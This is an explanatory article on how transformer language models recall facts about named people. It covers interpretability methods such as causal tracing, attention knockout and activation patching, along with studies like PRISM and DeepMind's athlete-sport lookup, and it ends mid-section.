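# How language models recall facts about named people

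## Names, tokens and the residual stream

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", many such models rank "basketball" first, although the word isn't in the prompt and nobody gave them a table of people and their biographies. The name triggers retrieval of the answer from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks, studies how this retrieval works.

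An *entity* is the person or thing a name refers to. A *mention* is one occurrence of a name in a text, whether full ("Michael Jordan"), partial ("Jordan") or an alias ("MJ"). The *relation* is the kind of fact the prompt is about, here the sport played, and the *attribute* is the answer, basketball. The network receives only mentions, so it has to identify the entity from them.

### One prompt, layer by layer

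Nearly all current language models are transformers. Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments from a fixed list (about 50,000 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model). The six words of the Jordan prompt are common enough to get one token each. Other names are split into several tokens. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives "Eiffel Tower" as four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and " Tower".

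The model looks up an embedding for each token, a vector of hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this point " Jordan" has the same embedding in a sentence about basketball as in one about Amman. An embedding can still help the model guess the next token in some cases. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that the path from the embedding to the output that skips all the layers helps to capture how often "Obama" follows "Barack".

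The vector at each position then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"; some authors write "feed-forward layer"). Neither kind of layer replaces the vector. It reads the current one, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the *residual stream*:

vector at a position = embedding + everything the attention layers added + everything the MLP layers added

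Attention layers consist of *attention heads*, the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query vector and takes its dot product with the key vector of that position and of each earlier one. The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to average a third set of vectors, the values, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. The MLP layers work on each position separately.

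*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) gives a deliberately idealised account of how a model processes "Michael Jordan plays". At the "Jordan" position, an attention head copies in information about "Michael" from the previous position. MLP layers combine the two names into a representation of the person and add associated facts, such as that he plays basketball and was a Chicago Bulls player. Another head copies this information to the last position. In the longer prompt, the last position is "of", four tokens after "Jordan". There the model multiplies the vector by an unembedding matrix to get a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The sport can influence the answer only if information about it has reached "of" before this step.

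Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the residual stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads delete information by reading it from the stream and writing back its negative.

### Why a name is a hard key

Adam Smith, who wrote *The Wealth of Nations*, shares the token "Adam" with the actor Adam Driver and the token "Smith" with the actor Will Smith. A model therefore can't store facts about these people in the simplest way, by attaching them to individual tokens.

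To tell from a name whether someone is an actor, a model needs some component that responds to the pair of tokens rather than to each one separately. Suppose instead that every token had a fixed score for "is an actor" and the network added the two scores in a name. Adam Driver and Will Smith would then have the same combined total as the economist Adam Smith and an unknown Will Driver, because both pairs of names use the same four tokens. If the two actors scored 1 each, the other two would also total 2, so at least one of them would score 1 or more and be classed as an actor.

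A second difficulty is that attention heads can't read later tokens. At "Adam", the stream can't hold anything specific to the economist Adam Smith, because the surname comes later. The model also can't be sure where a name ends. "Martin Luther" could be the German reformer, or the next token could be "King". The *final name token*, the last token of a mention, is therefore important. It is the first position where the whole name is available, and most of the information about the entity gathers there.

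### Neurons as detectors and writers

The component that can respond to a pair is the MLP neuron. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as two vectors: k, which detects a pattern in the stream, and v, which the neuron writes to the stream when it finds the pattern. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for an input x is

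MLP(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₙ)vₙ

where f is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. They call k a key and v a value, terms that have nothing to do with the keys and values of attention heads.

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* illustrates the idea with a neuron whose key is the sum of an "Eiffel" and a "Tower" feature and whose value means "in Paris". A Michael Jordan neuron would work the same way, computing a logical AND of the two names, which addition alone cannot do. Suppose "Michael" and "Jordan" each add 1 to x·k, and the neuron has a constant of −1. For the full name, the neuron computes f(1 + 1 − 1) = 1 and writes "plays basketball" at full strength. For Michael Smith, it computes f(1 + 0 − 1) = 0 and writes nothing.

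Neurons in a trained model often respond to more than one pattern. Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 neurons and gave annotators the 25 passages that activated each one most. The annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. One neuron in layer 1 responded to passages ending in "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. These labels describe only the strongest activations, not what a neuron contributes when it is weakly active. Weak activity may matter a good deal, because a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons. In at least 68% of cases, the token with the highest score in the layer's total output did not have the highest score in any single neuron's output. If the same is true of names, a layer adds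 a blend of hundreds of values at "Jordan".

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes the "gated" neurons in newer model families such as Llama, Gemma and OLMo, which have three vectors instead of a pair. Two of the vectors read from the stream. The neuron passes one reading through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other reading, and the product sets how much of the third vector it writes. If the product is negative, the neuron subtracts that vector. In twelve models of up to about nine billion parameters, neurons in the early and middle layers tended to add more of whatever direction they detected, while those in late layers tended to remove it. Gerstner and Schütze suspect that the early ones help to build up information about named entities, but this remains a hypothesis because they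 classified the neurons from the weights alone and not from what the neurons do when a model processes a name.

### Directions and subspaces

When we describe a model as "writing 'plays basketball' to the stream", we assume that a property corresponds to a *direction*, one line through the space of activations, which are the numbers a network computes for a given input. If u is a vector of length 1 along that line, the dot product u·x measures how strongly an activation vector x has the property. A *subspace* is the space spanned by one or more directions. An attribute with many possible values, such as a sport or a birth year, may need several directions.

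To find the part of x that lies in a subspace, one projects x onto it. For perpendicular directions u₁ to uₖ, each of length 1, the projection is

Px = (u₁·x)u₁ + (u₂·x)u₂ + … + (uₖ·x)uₖ

If the spanning vectors are independent but not orthonormal, the projection onto their span is P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, where the columns of V are those vectors.

Take an invented stream with three dimensions, in which the vector at "Jordan" is x = (5, 5, 2). Let u₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) separate basketball (positive) from baseball (negative), and let u₂ = (0, 0, 1) separate team sports from individual ones. The readings are

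u₁·x = 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 and u₂·x = 2

so the projection is 7(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2(0, 0, 1) = (4.2, 5.6, 2). Subtracting it from x leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0), which is perpendicular to both directions and holds whatever the vector encodes besides sport.

*Talking Heads*, a study of how layers pass information to one another, found that early layers write features into low-dimensional subspaces that later layers read. It identified a three-dimensional one in GPT-2.

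Models do not represent every feature linearly, however. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for and against the idea that networks represent features as directions. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as a circle. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found linear representations for relations whose two members often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer pairings such as a company and its chief executive. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linearity means little without a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. The chief-executive result is a reason to test each relation separately when studying facts about people.

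### More people than dimensions

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) illustrates that three dimensions have room for at most three features that do not overlap. Likewise, a residual stream with several thousand dimensions has room for at most several thousand, but far more people than that have a Wikipedia page. The network gets around this limit through *superposition*, storing more features than it has neurons or dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

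Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, they kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

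Features that share dimensions interfere with each other. When five features are arranged as a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so a feature present at strength 1 produces a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31 on each neighbour and about −0.81 on the other two. A ReLU discards the negative readings, and a modest threshold removes the readings of 0.31. Several features present together can still cause errors because their false readings add up. Facts about people suit this scheme because any one passage mentions very few of the people a model has stored facts about.

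*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) bounds the number of dimensions a model needs to store m features when at most k are present at once and later layers must read each one with a single dot product. That number grows roughly as k² log m, so storing one more person requires almost no extra dimensions, while allowing one more feature to be present at the same time requires many more. The theorem shows that features can be arranged this compactly, but it doesn't show that training finds such an arrangement.

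Evidence from full-sized models comes mostly from sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to express an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large dictionary. *Representational Capacity* (2026) cites one feature for "parts of individual names, especially last names". It also cites millions of features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, far more than the model has dimensions. Researchers choose the size of the dictionary, so the count is a poor measure of how much the model stores, but it is consistent with the results from the toy networks.

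### Reading a property and changing it

The usual way to look for a direction is to train a *linear probe*. A researcher records the vector at the final token of each of many athletes' names, labels it with the athlete's sport, fits a linear classifier and tests it on names not used in the fitting. If the classifier predicts those athletes' sports accurately, the vectors contain information about the sport that a dot product can extract.

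A probe that predicts a person's sport from the residual stream does not show that the model uses that information. Names hint at nationality, which correlates with sport, so a probe can score above chance on that correlation alone. Or the sport may be represented, but no later attention head copies it anywhere. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, either. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, where linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%.

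Garg and colleagues distinguish the vector along which a network writes a feature from the vector that reads it back, and under superposition the two can differ. Suppose a network with a two-dimensional residual stream writes "basketball" along (1, 0) and "American" along (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads basketball without picking up American, because its dot product with the basketball vector is 1 and with the American vector is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The corresponding probe for American is (0, 1.25). Adding the basketball probe to the stream to try to make the model treat someone as a basketball player therefore also lowers the American reading by about 0.94.

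To learn what the model uses, researchers have to change its activations and observe the output. In *activation patching*, the researcher runs "Babe Ruth plays the sport of", saves the vector at "Ruth" after some layer, then runs the Jordan prompt and replaces the vector at "Jordan" with the saved one. If the answer changes from basketball to baseball, the vector at that position and layer carried information that determines the sport. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues) used a causal intervention to find which activations are decisive for a factual prediction.

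Overwriting the whole vector brings along everything else about Ruth, so it cannot show which direction mattered. A narrower patch replaces only the part inside a subspace: x′ = x − Px + Py. In the three-dimensional example, let Ruth's vector be y = (−5, 0, 2). Its readings are −3 and 2, its projection is (−1.8, −2.4, 2), and the patched vector is

x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 0) + (−1.8, −2.4, 2) = (−1, −3, 2)

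which has Ruth's sport and Jordan's everything else. If the model now answers "baseball", changing the subspace was enough to change the answer.

Steering, a cruder intervention than patching, amplifies a direction in the network's activations. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) report that Anthropic's researchers fixed a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz take this to show that the feature is a "causal lever" rather than a "passive correlate". However, that setting is far above any value the network produces unaided. Patching stays closer to normal operation because it uses values from a real run, although it may create a vector that no actual name would produce, such as one combining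 Jordan's biography with Ruth's sport.

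## Tracing a fact from the name to the answer

Researchers can repeat activation patching at every layer and token position to map where a model holds the information that determines its answer. Meng and colleagues did this in 2022 with a variant they call *causal tracing*. The standard account of how a transformer recalls a fact comes from their map and a 2023 study of how information travels between positions. Researchers have since revised the account, because attention plays a larger part in some newer models and some correct answers involve no recall.

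### Damaging a name and repairing it

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on one prompt, for example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt as usual. The researcher saves its activations and the probability of "basketball".
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "Michael" and "Jordan". The model can no longer tell whom the prompt is about, and the probability of "basketball" falls.
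3. In the restored run, the model starts from the same noisy embeddings, but at one position and layer the researcher replaces the vector with the one from the clean run. The later layers continue from there without further interference.

The *indirect effect* of a vector is the probability that it brings back:

indirect effect = P(basketball) in the restored run − P(basketball) in the corrupted run

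Suppose the probability of the correct answer is 60% in the clean run, 10% in the corrupted run and 45% after the researcher restores the vector at "Jordan" in layer 15. The indirect effect is then 35 percentage points. Every other trace of the name is noisy, so the restored vector must hold much of the information about Jordan needed to answer.

Meng and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 XL, an open model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They used 1,000 prompts that the model completes correctly, drawn from CounterFact, their dataset of facts about people and other entities. They repeated each test with ten noise samples. The noise, which had three times the standard deviation of the token embeddings, cut the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5% on average.

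Restoring a single vector brought the answer back at two sites. One, unsurprisingly, was the last position of the prompt, in the late layers. The other was the final name token, in the middle layers, where the average indirect effect peaked at 8.7 percentage points in layer 15 (counting from 0), nearly half of the probability that the noise had removed.

To learn which components had put the information there, the researchers restored the outputs of MLP layers or attention layers instead of the whole residual stream. Restoring a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the final name token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points, around layer 17, while the attention effect reached only 1.6. At the last position, attention mattered more, with its effect peaking at about 8 points around layer 32.

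A clean vector from layer 5 could help because it already contains the fact, or because later MLP layers use it to look the fact up. Meng and colleagues tested these possibilities by restoring the vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, but those from higher layers kept most of it. The vectors from the lowest layers therefore seem to identify the entity in a form that the MLP layers convert into facts. The researchers hypothesised that middle MLP layers take in a representation of the entity and add its memorised properties, which attention in high layers then copies to the last position.

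They saw the same two sites in GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. But some prompts departed from the average. When GPT-2 XL completed a sentence about where Madame de Montesson died, the title "Madame" seemed to matter most, rather than the end of her name. In another prompt, no group of MLP layers within the person's name was decisive. The model's answer, that the person played the piano, seemed to come from the word "performing".

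### How sharp the peak is

Restoring a clean activation in a damaged run tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to recover the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) contrasts this with putting a corrupted activation into a clean run, which tests whether the original was *necessary*. The peak at the final name token shows sufficiency, so the same information could also exist elsewhere. The peak also doesn't identify the best layer to edit for changing a fact, as Kowshik and Feucht (2024) note when summarizing this research in *Factual Association*.

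The noise also produces embeddings unlike any that occurred in training, and may disrupt more than the model's knowledge of the subject. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, therefore replaced the subject with a similar one of the same length in tokens, for example changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". On 145 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 XL, this largely removed the pronounced MLP peak near layer 16, which was two to five times as high with noise.

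Restoring several layers together also sharpened the peak. Under the original noise and probability measure, the joint effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The choice of measure also affected how much the last token of the name stood out. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects and measured probability, that token had 4.3 times as much total effect as the middle tokens of the name. When they instead measured the difference between the two competing answers' logits, the ratio fell to 1.2.

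They do not dismiss the results obtained with noise, but recall in GPT-2 XL is probably spread over more layers and name tokens than the first maps suggested.

### Blocking the path to the answer

Causal tracing locates information but doesn't show how it moves. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied this movement directly by blocking attention between chosen positions and measuring the effect on the answer. Their method, *attention knockout*, sets the attention score for a pair of positions to minus infinity before the softmax in every head of a layer. This makes the attention weight exactly zero, so the later position receives nothing directly from the earlier one in that layer.

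If a route were blocked at only one layer, information could still pass in the layer before or after, so the team blocked each route over a window of neighbouring layers, nine in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. They tested each model on about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it already completed correctly.

Blocking the last position from attending to the subject's name in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered the probability by 35–45%, mostly in earlier layers. This suggests that in the Jordan prompt, the last position takes in "plays the sport of" first and information about Jordan afterwards.

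In GPT-2 XL, the team also blocked attention to selected name tokens. If the last position could still attend to the final name token, the prediction usually remained intact. If it could attend only to an earlier part of the name, the probability typically fell by 50–100%. This is more direct evidence than causal tracing for the role of the final name token, because it tests which tokens the last position draws information from.

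Part of the 60% drop has little to do with names, because GPT models depend heavily on whatever token comes first in the prompt, and that token often belongs to the name. When the researchers blocked the rest of the name but not the first position, the probability fell by up to 40%.

### Four stages of recall

Together, the two studies suggest that recall has four stages, which overlap in their layers.

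**Combining the name.** In the first layers, attention brings information from "Michael" to "Jordan". Meng and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, where attention in the first layers had a clearer effect at the final name token than in GPT-2 XL. They suggest that models with fewer layers have to process the name within a layer or two.

**Enrichment.** The early and middle MLP layers then add the subject's attributes to the vector at the final token of the name. To measure this, Geva and colleagues took that vector after each layer and applied the unembedding matrix to it, as if it had come from the last layer. They then calculated the *attributes rate*, which is the share of the 50 highest-scoring tokens that appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject, leaving out common words.

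For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, the highest-scoring tokens in GPT-2 XL included "Jr", "Sr" and "era" at layer 25, and "Hockey", "NHL" and "Rangers" by layer 35. Across all subjects, the attribute rate at the final name token approached 50% in the upper layers. Averaging the name's token embeddings gave only 4.1%, so most of the attributes must come from later processing.

The MLP layers add most of the information about the person. When the team set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at the final name token, the attributes rate at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. The team also found individual neurons that raised the scores of words related to the person. One in layer 4, active for Leonard Bernstein, raised the scores of "violin", "opera" and "Orchestra".

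The attributes rate is a loose measure. "National" can count as an attribute of an athlete just because it appears in an article about that athlete, and the unembedding matrix gives only an approximate reading of vectors from early layers. So a rate of 50% doesn't mean that the vector holds half of the model's information about someone.

**Passing on the relation.** Meanwhile, attention carries the relation to the last position, mostly in the early layers. In GPT-2 XL, blocking this attention in any single layer made no significant difference, which suggests the transfer is spread over several layers.

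In the final step, attribute extraction, attention in the upper layers copies the requested attribute from the final name token to the last position. Geva and colleagues used the unembedding matrix to convert what each attention layer added at the last position into token scores. For 68.2% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 76.7% in GPT-J, the top-scoring token from at least one attention layer was the model's eventual answer. For MLP layers, the figures were 31.3% and 41%. When the team blocked attention to the name in GPT-2 XL, the attention figure fell to 30.2%.

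The heads can pick out an attribute that is not the most prominent one at the name. Before extraction, the correct attribute ranked about 1,000th on average among the tokens that the vector at the final name token favoured. Some heads also store associations in their own weights. One in layer 31 links "Sven" to "Swedish" and "Hiro" to "Japanese", which would let a model guess a person's nationality from the name alone.

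### The account in other models

*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) calls much of this account a "canonical picture", to which later work has added several mechanisms whose contributions add together. Parts of the account also hold outside ordinary transformers. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports that blocking the subject's tokens lowers the probability of the right answer in Mamba, a family of models that carries information forward without standard attention. As in GPT-2, the drop came in the later middle layers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the early and late sites in all four models it traced, although recall was more distributed in the diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

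The roles of MLP and attention layers vary more between models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters. In GPT models and most Llama models, early MLP layers at the final name token were again the most important. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models built on them, restoring early attention layers had an unusually large effect.

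Choe and colleagues got conflicting results on how much Qwen depends on attention. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, cutting out the MLP layers with the most concentrated effects removed 84% of the recovery, while cutting out the corresponding attention layers removed only 8%. Yet when they set attention outputs to zero over five consecutive early layers, the final name token lost many of its attributes. They argue that information can bypass a single severed attention layer. The results fit better with Qwen needing both components early on than with attention simply replacing the MLP layers.

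Models also recall some facts by a second route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examined how four open models recall facts that depend on a stated year. In one route, the final name token comes to carry the facts for that year. In the other, information about the year goes directly to the last position, where the MLP layers favour the matching answer. The models used both routes for most prompts, and the effects added up. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) departs further from the idea of a single sequence of stages. It describes retrieval as redundant and spread over layers that need not be adjacent.

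### Guessing from the sound of a name

All these experiments need prompts that make the model recall a fact. Meng, Geva and their teams chose prompts that the model answered correctly, but a model can answer correctly without recalling the fact. If it completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden", it may have recalled where the author was born, or it may have produced that answer only because her name sounds Swedish.

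In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025) developed a method called PRISM to distinguish these cases. They built a separate dataset for each of three models, GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, because one model may recall a fact that another only guesses. The prompts cover seven relations, including place of birth, citizenship and field of work, and each relation has at least five differently worded templates.

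For *exact recall*, the answer had to be correct and appear among the model's top three predictions for at least five wordings. The subject also had to pass a popularity threshold of 1,000 Wikipedia page views. Finally, the researchers discarded any prompt whose answer the model could have reached by a shortcut. They used three filters:

- **Name bias.** They asked the model to complete "[name] is a common name in the following country:", with a similar prompt for cities. If the answer was among the ten likeliest tokens, they discarded the prompt.
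- **Prompt bias.** They replaced the name with "He" or "She". If the answer was still among the top ten, the rest of the sentence could explain it.
- **Lexical overlap.** They discarded answers that repeated part of the name.

For *heuristics*, the researchers used invented subjects, so the model cannot have memorised anything about them. They generated 1,000 fantasy names and 200 each of German, Korean, Russian, French and Japanese names, along with names for towns, companies and bands, and checked that none matched an entry in the Wikidata database. They kept answers that were stable across at least five wordings and that exactly one filter could explain. For example, GPT-2 XL consistently gave Japan as Hirashima Hideyoshi's country of citizenship.

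*Guesswork* consists of answers about obscure real subjects, where the answer reached the top three for only one wording. A fourth set, *generic text*, contains ordinary Wikipedia sentences rather than requests for a fact. The table gives examples for GPT-2 XL and the effect of attention knockout in each set.

| Scenario | Prompt and prediction | Prompts in the set | Largest fall in probability when the last position cannot attend to the name |
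|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 | 80% |
| Heuristics | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 | none |
| Guesswork | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" (correct: Philadelphia) | 3,282 | 40% |
| Generic text | "Nara also enjoyed success in the" → "singles" | 1,000 | 7% |

Causal tracing also separated the sets. Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle MLP layers at the final name token. For guesses and generic text, the vectors that mattered most were in the late layers at the last position. For heuristics, no position stood out, though the final name token mattered more than in generic text. Saynova and colleagues then examined which components produce the answer and concluded that, for both guesses and heuristics, it comes largely from MLP layers at the last position. The two Llama models gave similar tracing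 results.

Blocking the name had no effect on heuristics, which is odd because "Japan" can hardly follow from "who has a citizenship of" alone. This is partly because the set mixes two shortcuts. Blocking the name raised the probability of answers that came from the wording of the prompt and slightly lowered the probability of answers that came from the sound of the name. Saynova and colleagues don't explain why this decrease is so small. A name's apparent origin may reach the last position through many layers, or through the tokens in between, so that blocking the direct route for nine layers makes little difference.

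### What the earlier averages contained

Saynova and colleagues also averaged results over a mix of exact recall, heuristic and guesswork prompts in roughly equal numbers. The average showed the familiar peak at the final name token, although the heuristic and guesswork prompts, about two-thirds of the total, didn't show it on their own. An average over CounterFact could therefore show the peak even if many of its prompts involve no recall.

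Shortcuts could explain 510 of the 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The wording of the prompt could explain 335, the sound of the name 155, and either one a further 20. The model may not have used the shortcut in these cases. It may well recall where Astrid Lindgren was born, even though her name suggests the answer. The filters used to detect shortcuts also miss some. GPT-2 XL associated the invented name Nina Schopenhauer with philosophy, perhaps by confusing it with Arthur Schopenhauer, and no filter caught this.

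The PRISM results support the enrichment and extraction stages for facts that a model has memorised. The role of the name is even clearer in PRISM than in CounterFact, with a fall of 80% instead of 60%. The results give less support to the early transfer of the relation. Blocking the relation lowered the probability by 15–45% for exact recall but by 50% for guesses, so guesses may have inflated the original estimate.

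The contrast between the sets may partly reflect the model's confidence rather than the source of its answers. The main tracing results come from the highest-probability predictions in each set. When Saynova and colleagues traced low-probability predictions, the last position mattered more. The exact recall set for GPT-2 XL is also narrow, as its 1,322 prompts come from only 191 facts, some about places and organisations.

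A model can still answer wrongly when a lot of information flows from the name. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) measured how much information the attention layers in Llama 3 8B carried from the subject's tokens to the last position. In the middle layers, the flow was large for correct answers and for wrong answers that the model associated with the subject. It was consistently weaker for other wrong answers.

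## Looking up athletes' sports from two-part names

Causal tracing and attention knockout place the enrichment stage in the early and middle MLP layers, at the final name token, but they don't explain how those layers get from two name tokens to facts about a person. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five posts from Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to explain this neuron by neuron for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. They isolated five MLP layers that can do the lookup almost on their own. They largely failed to explain what happens inside those layers, but they ruled out the simplest explanations.

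Researchers at Google DeepMind used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, because it was the smallest model that could do the task well for many athletes. They started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and whose sport the model gave a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with a worked example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", followed by "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Without the example, the model often predicted "his" or "her" as the next word. The researchers chose golf so the example would not favour any of the three possible answers.

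Selecting athletes whose sport the model gets right lets in some lucky guesses. If the model picked a sport at random for 1,000 athletes it knew nothing about, it would be right about roughly 333 of them. The 50% threshold removes low-confidence guesses but not confident ones based on the sound of a name, which the PRISM filters were later designed to catch.

### Why the scores can't simply add up

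Fixed token scores can't tell the economist Adam Smith from the actors who share his names. Giving first names and surnames separate scores doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model classes someone as a basketball player when s(first name) + t(surname) is above a threshold θ. Let A B and C D be basketball players, and let A D and C B, who have the same names in crossed order, be baseball players. The scores must then satisfy

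s(A) + t(B) > θ and s(C) + t(D) > θ

s(A) + t(D) < θ and s(C) + t(B) < θ

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that s(A) + s(C) + t(B) + t(D) is above 2θ, but adding the two in the second line shows that the same sum is below 2θ, so no choice of scores satisfies all four inequalities.

Adding vectors has the same limitation. If the model stores a vector a for the first name and b for the surname and adds them, taking the dot product of the sum with any vector w gives w·(a + b) = w·a + w·b, which is again the sum of one score per name part. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If a linear readout scores both of them above the threshold, it must also score at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan above it.

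Adding a name's tokens together still gets some athletes' sports right, because a few tokens belong to only one athlete in the set. Google DeepMind's team trained a linear probe on these sums, and it was right about 50% of the time on athletes left out of its training, compared with 33% for random guessing. To do much better, the model has to respond to the combination of tokens.

### Cutting the model down to five layers

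The researchers worked backwards from the model's answer using *path patching*, a variant of activation patching. They ran the model on one athlete, replaced a single component's output at the last position with its output for an athlete who plays a different sport, and let the change reach only the final logits. Most of the direct effect came from a few attention heads, which attended mainly to the final name token. The most important was head 20 in layer 16 (counting from 0).

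Once its attention weights are fixed, a head applies a linear map to the vectors it reads. The team could therefore build a sport classifier from the model's own weights, without training a probe:

score for a sport = u · W(x − x̄)

Here x is the vector at the final name token, x̄ is its average over all athletes, W is the matrix that head 20 applies to its input, and u is the unembedding vector for "baseball", "basketball" or "football". Google DeepMind's researchers prefer this kind of classifier to a trained probe because it is harder to overfit and its role in the model is clear. They had selected only athletes whose sport the model got right, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 98% when the classifier replaced everything from layer 16 onwards.

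They then applied the same classifier to earlier layers and removed other parts of the model:

- **The rest of the prompt.** They gave the model only a start-of-text marker and the athlete's name. Accuracy dropped a little, so the model looks up the sport whether or not anything in the prompt has mentioned sport.
- **Later attention.** They replaced the output of every attention layer from layer 2 onwards with its average, a step known as mean ablation. This had only a slight effect, whereas removing attention layer 0 or 1 was catastrophic.
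- **MLP layer 1.** Replacing its output with the average cost about four percentage points. This layer seems to help later heads detect whether the person is an athlete at all, and contributes little to identifying the sport.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy when read after layer 6 | Accuracy when read after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to the layer being read | about 90% | 98% |
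| Name alone, no attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% | 94% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% | 90% |

Accuracy rises quickly up to about layer 6 and levels off by layer 8. Some later MLP layers, especially 8, 11 and 13, still affect the answer. The team suspects that they strengthen a signal produced by earlier layers.

For names of exactly two tokens, the researchers could simplify the first stage further by fixing the attention weights in layers 0 and 1. The vector that enters MLP layer 2 at "Jordan" is then a plain sum:

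x = F(Michael) + L(Jordan) + constant

F and L are lookup tables with one vector per token. L, the surname table, adds the token's ordinary embedding to the output of MLP layer 0. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel within a block, so MLP layer 0 receives only the token's own embedding and works as a second embedding table. F, the first-name table, contains what the heads in layers 0 and 1 carry over from the previous position. The vectors in the two tables lie in different subspaces, so later layers can distinguish Duncan the first name from Duncan the surname.

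In the reduced circuit, attention layers 0 and 1 bring the first name's information to the surname's position, MLP layers 2 to 6 look up the person, and a linear map reads off the sport. On a filtered set of two-token names, the circuit gave the correct sport for 86% of athletes. No linear map can separate the crossed names from the kind of sum that the MLP layers receive, so these layers must supply the nonlinear step.

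The circuit is an approximation, since it gets the sport wrong for 14% of those athletes. High accuracy is also fairly easy to reach here, because the circuit only has to rank the correct sport above two others. The lookup doesn't always happen at the final name token. For some longer names, head 20 attended to the token before it, perhaps because the first four of five tokens were already enough to identify the athlete.

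### Combining the names in one step

The obvious candidate for the nonlinear step is a neuron that computes a logical AND of "Michael" and "Jordan". One neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret but wasteful, so Google DeepMind's researchers tested a version that uses superposition. Their *single-step detokenization* hypothesis (detokenization means turning raw tokens into a concept) is that each athlete activates many neurons, each of which also responds to many other athletes.

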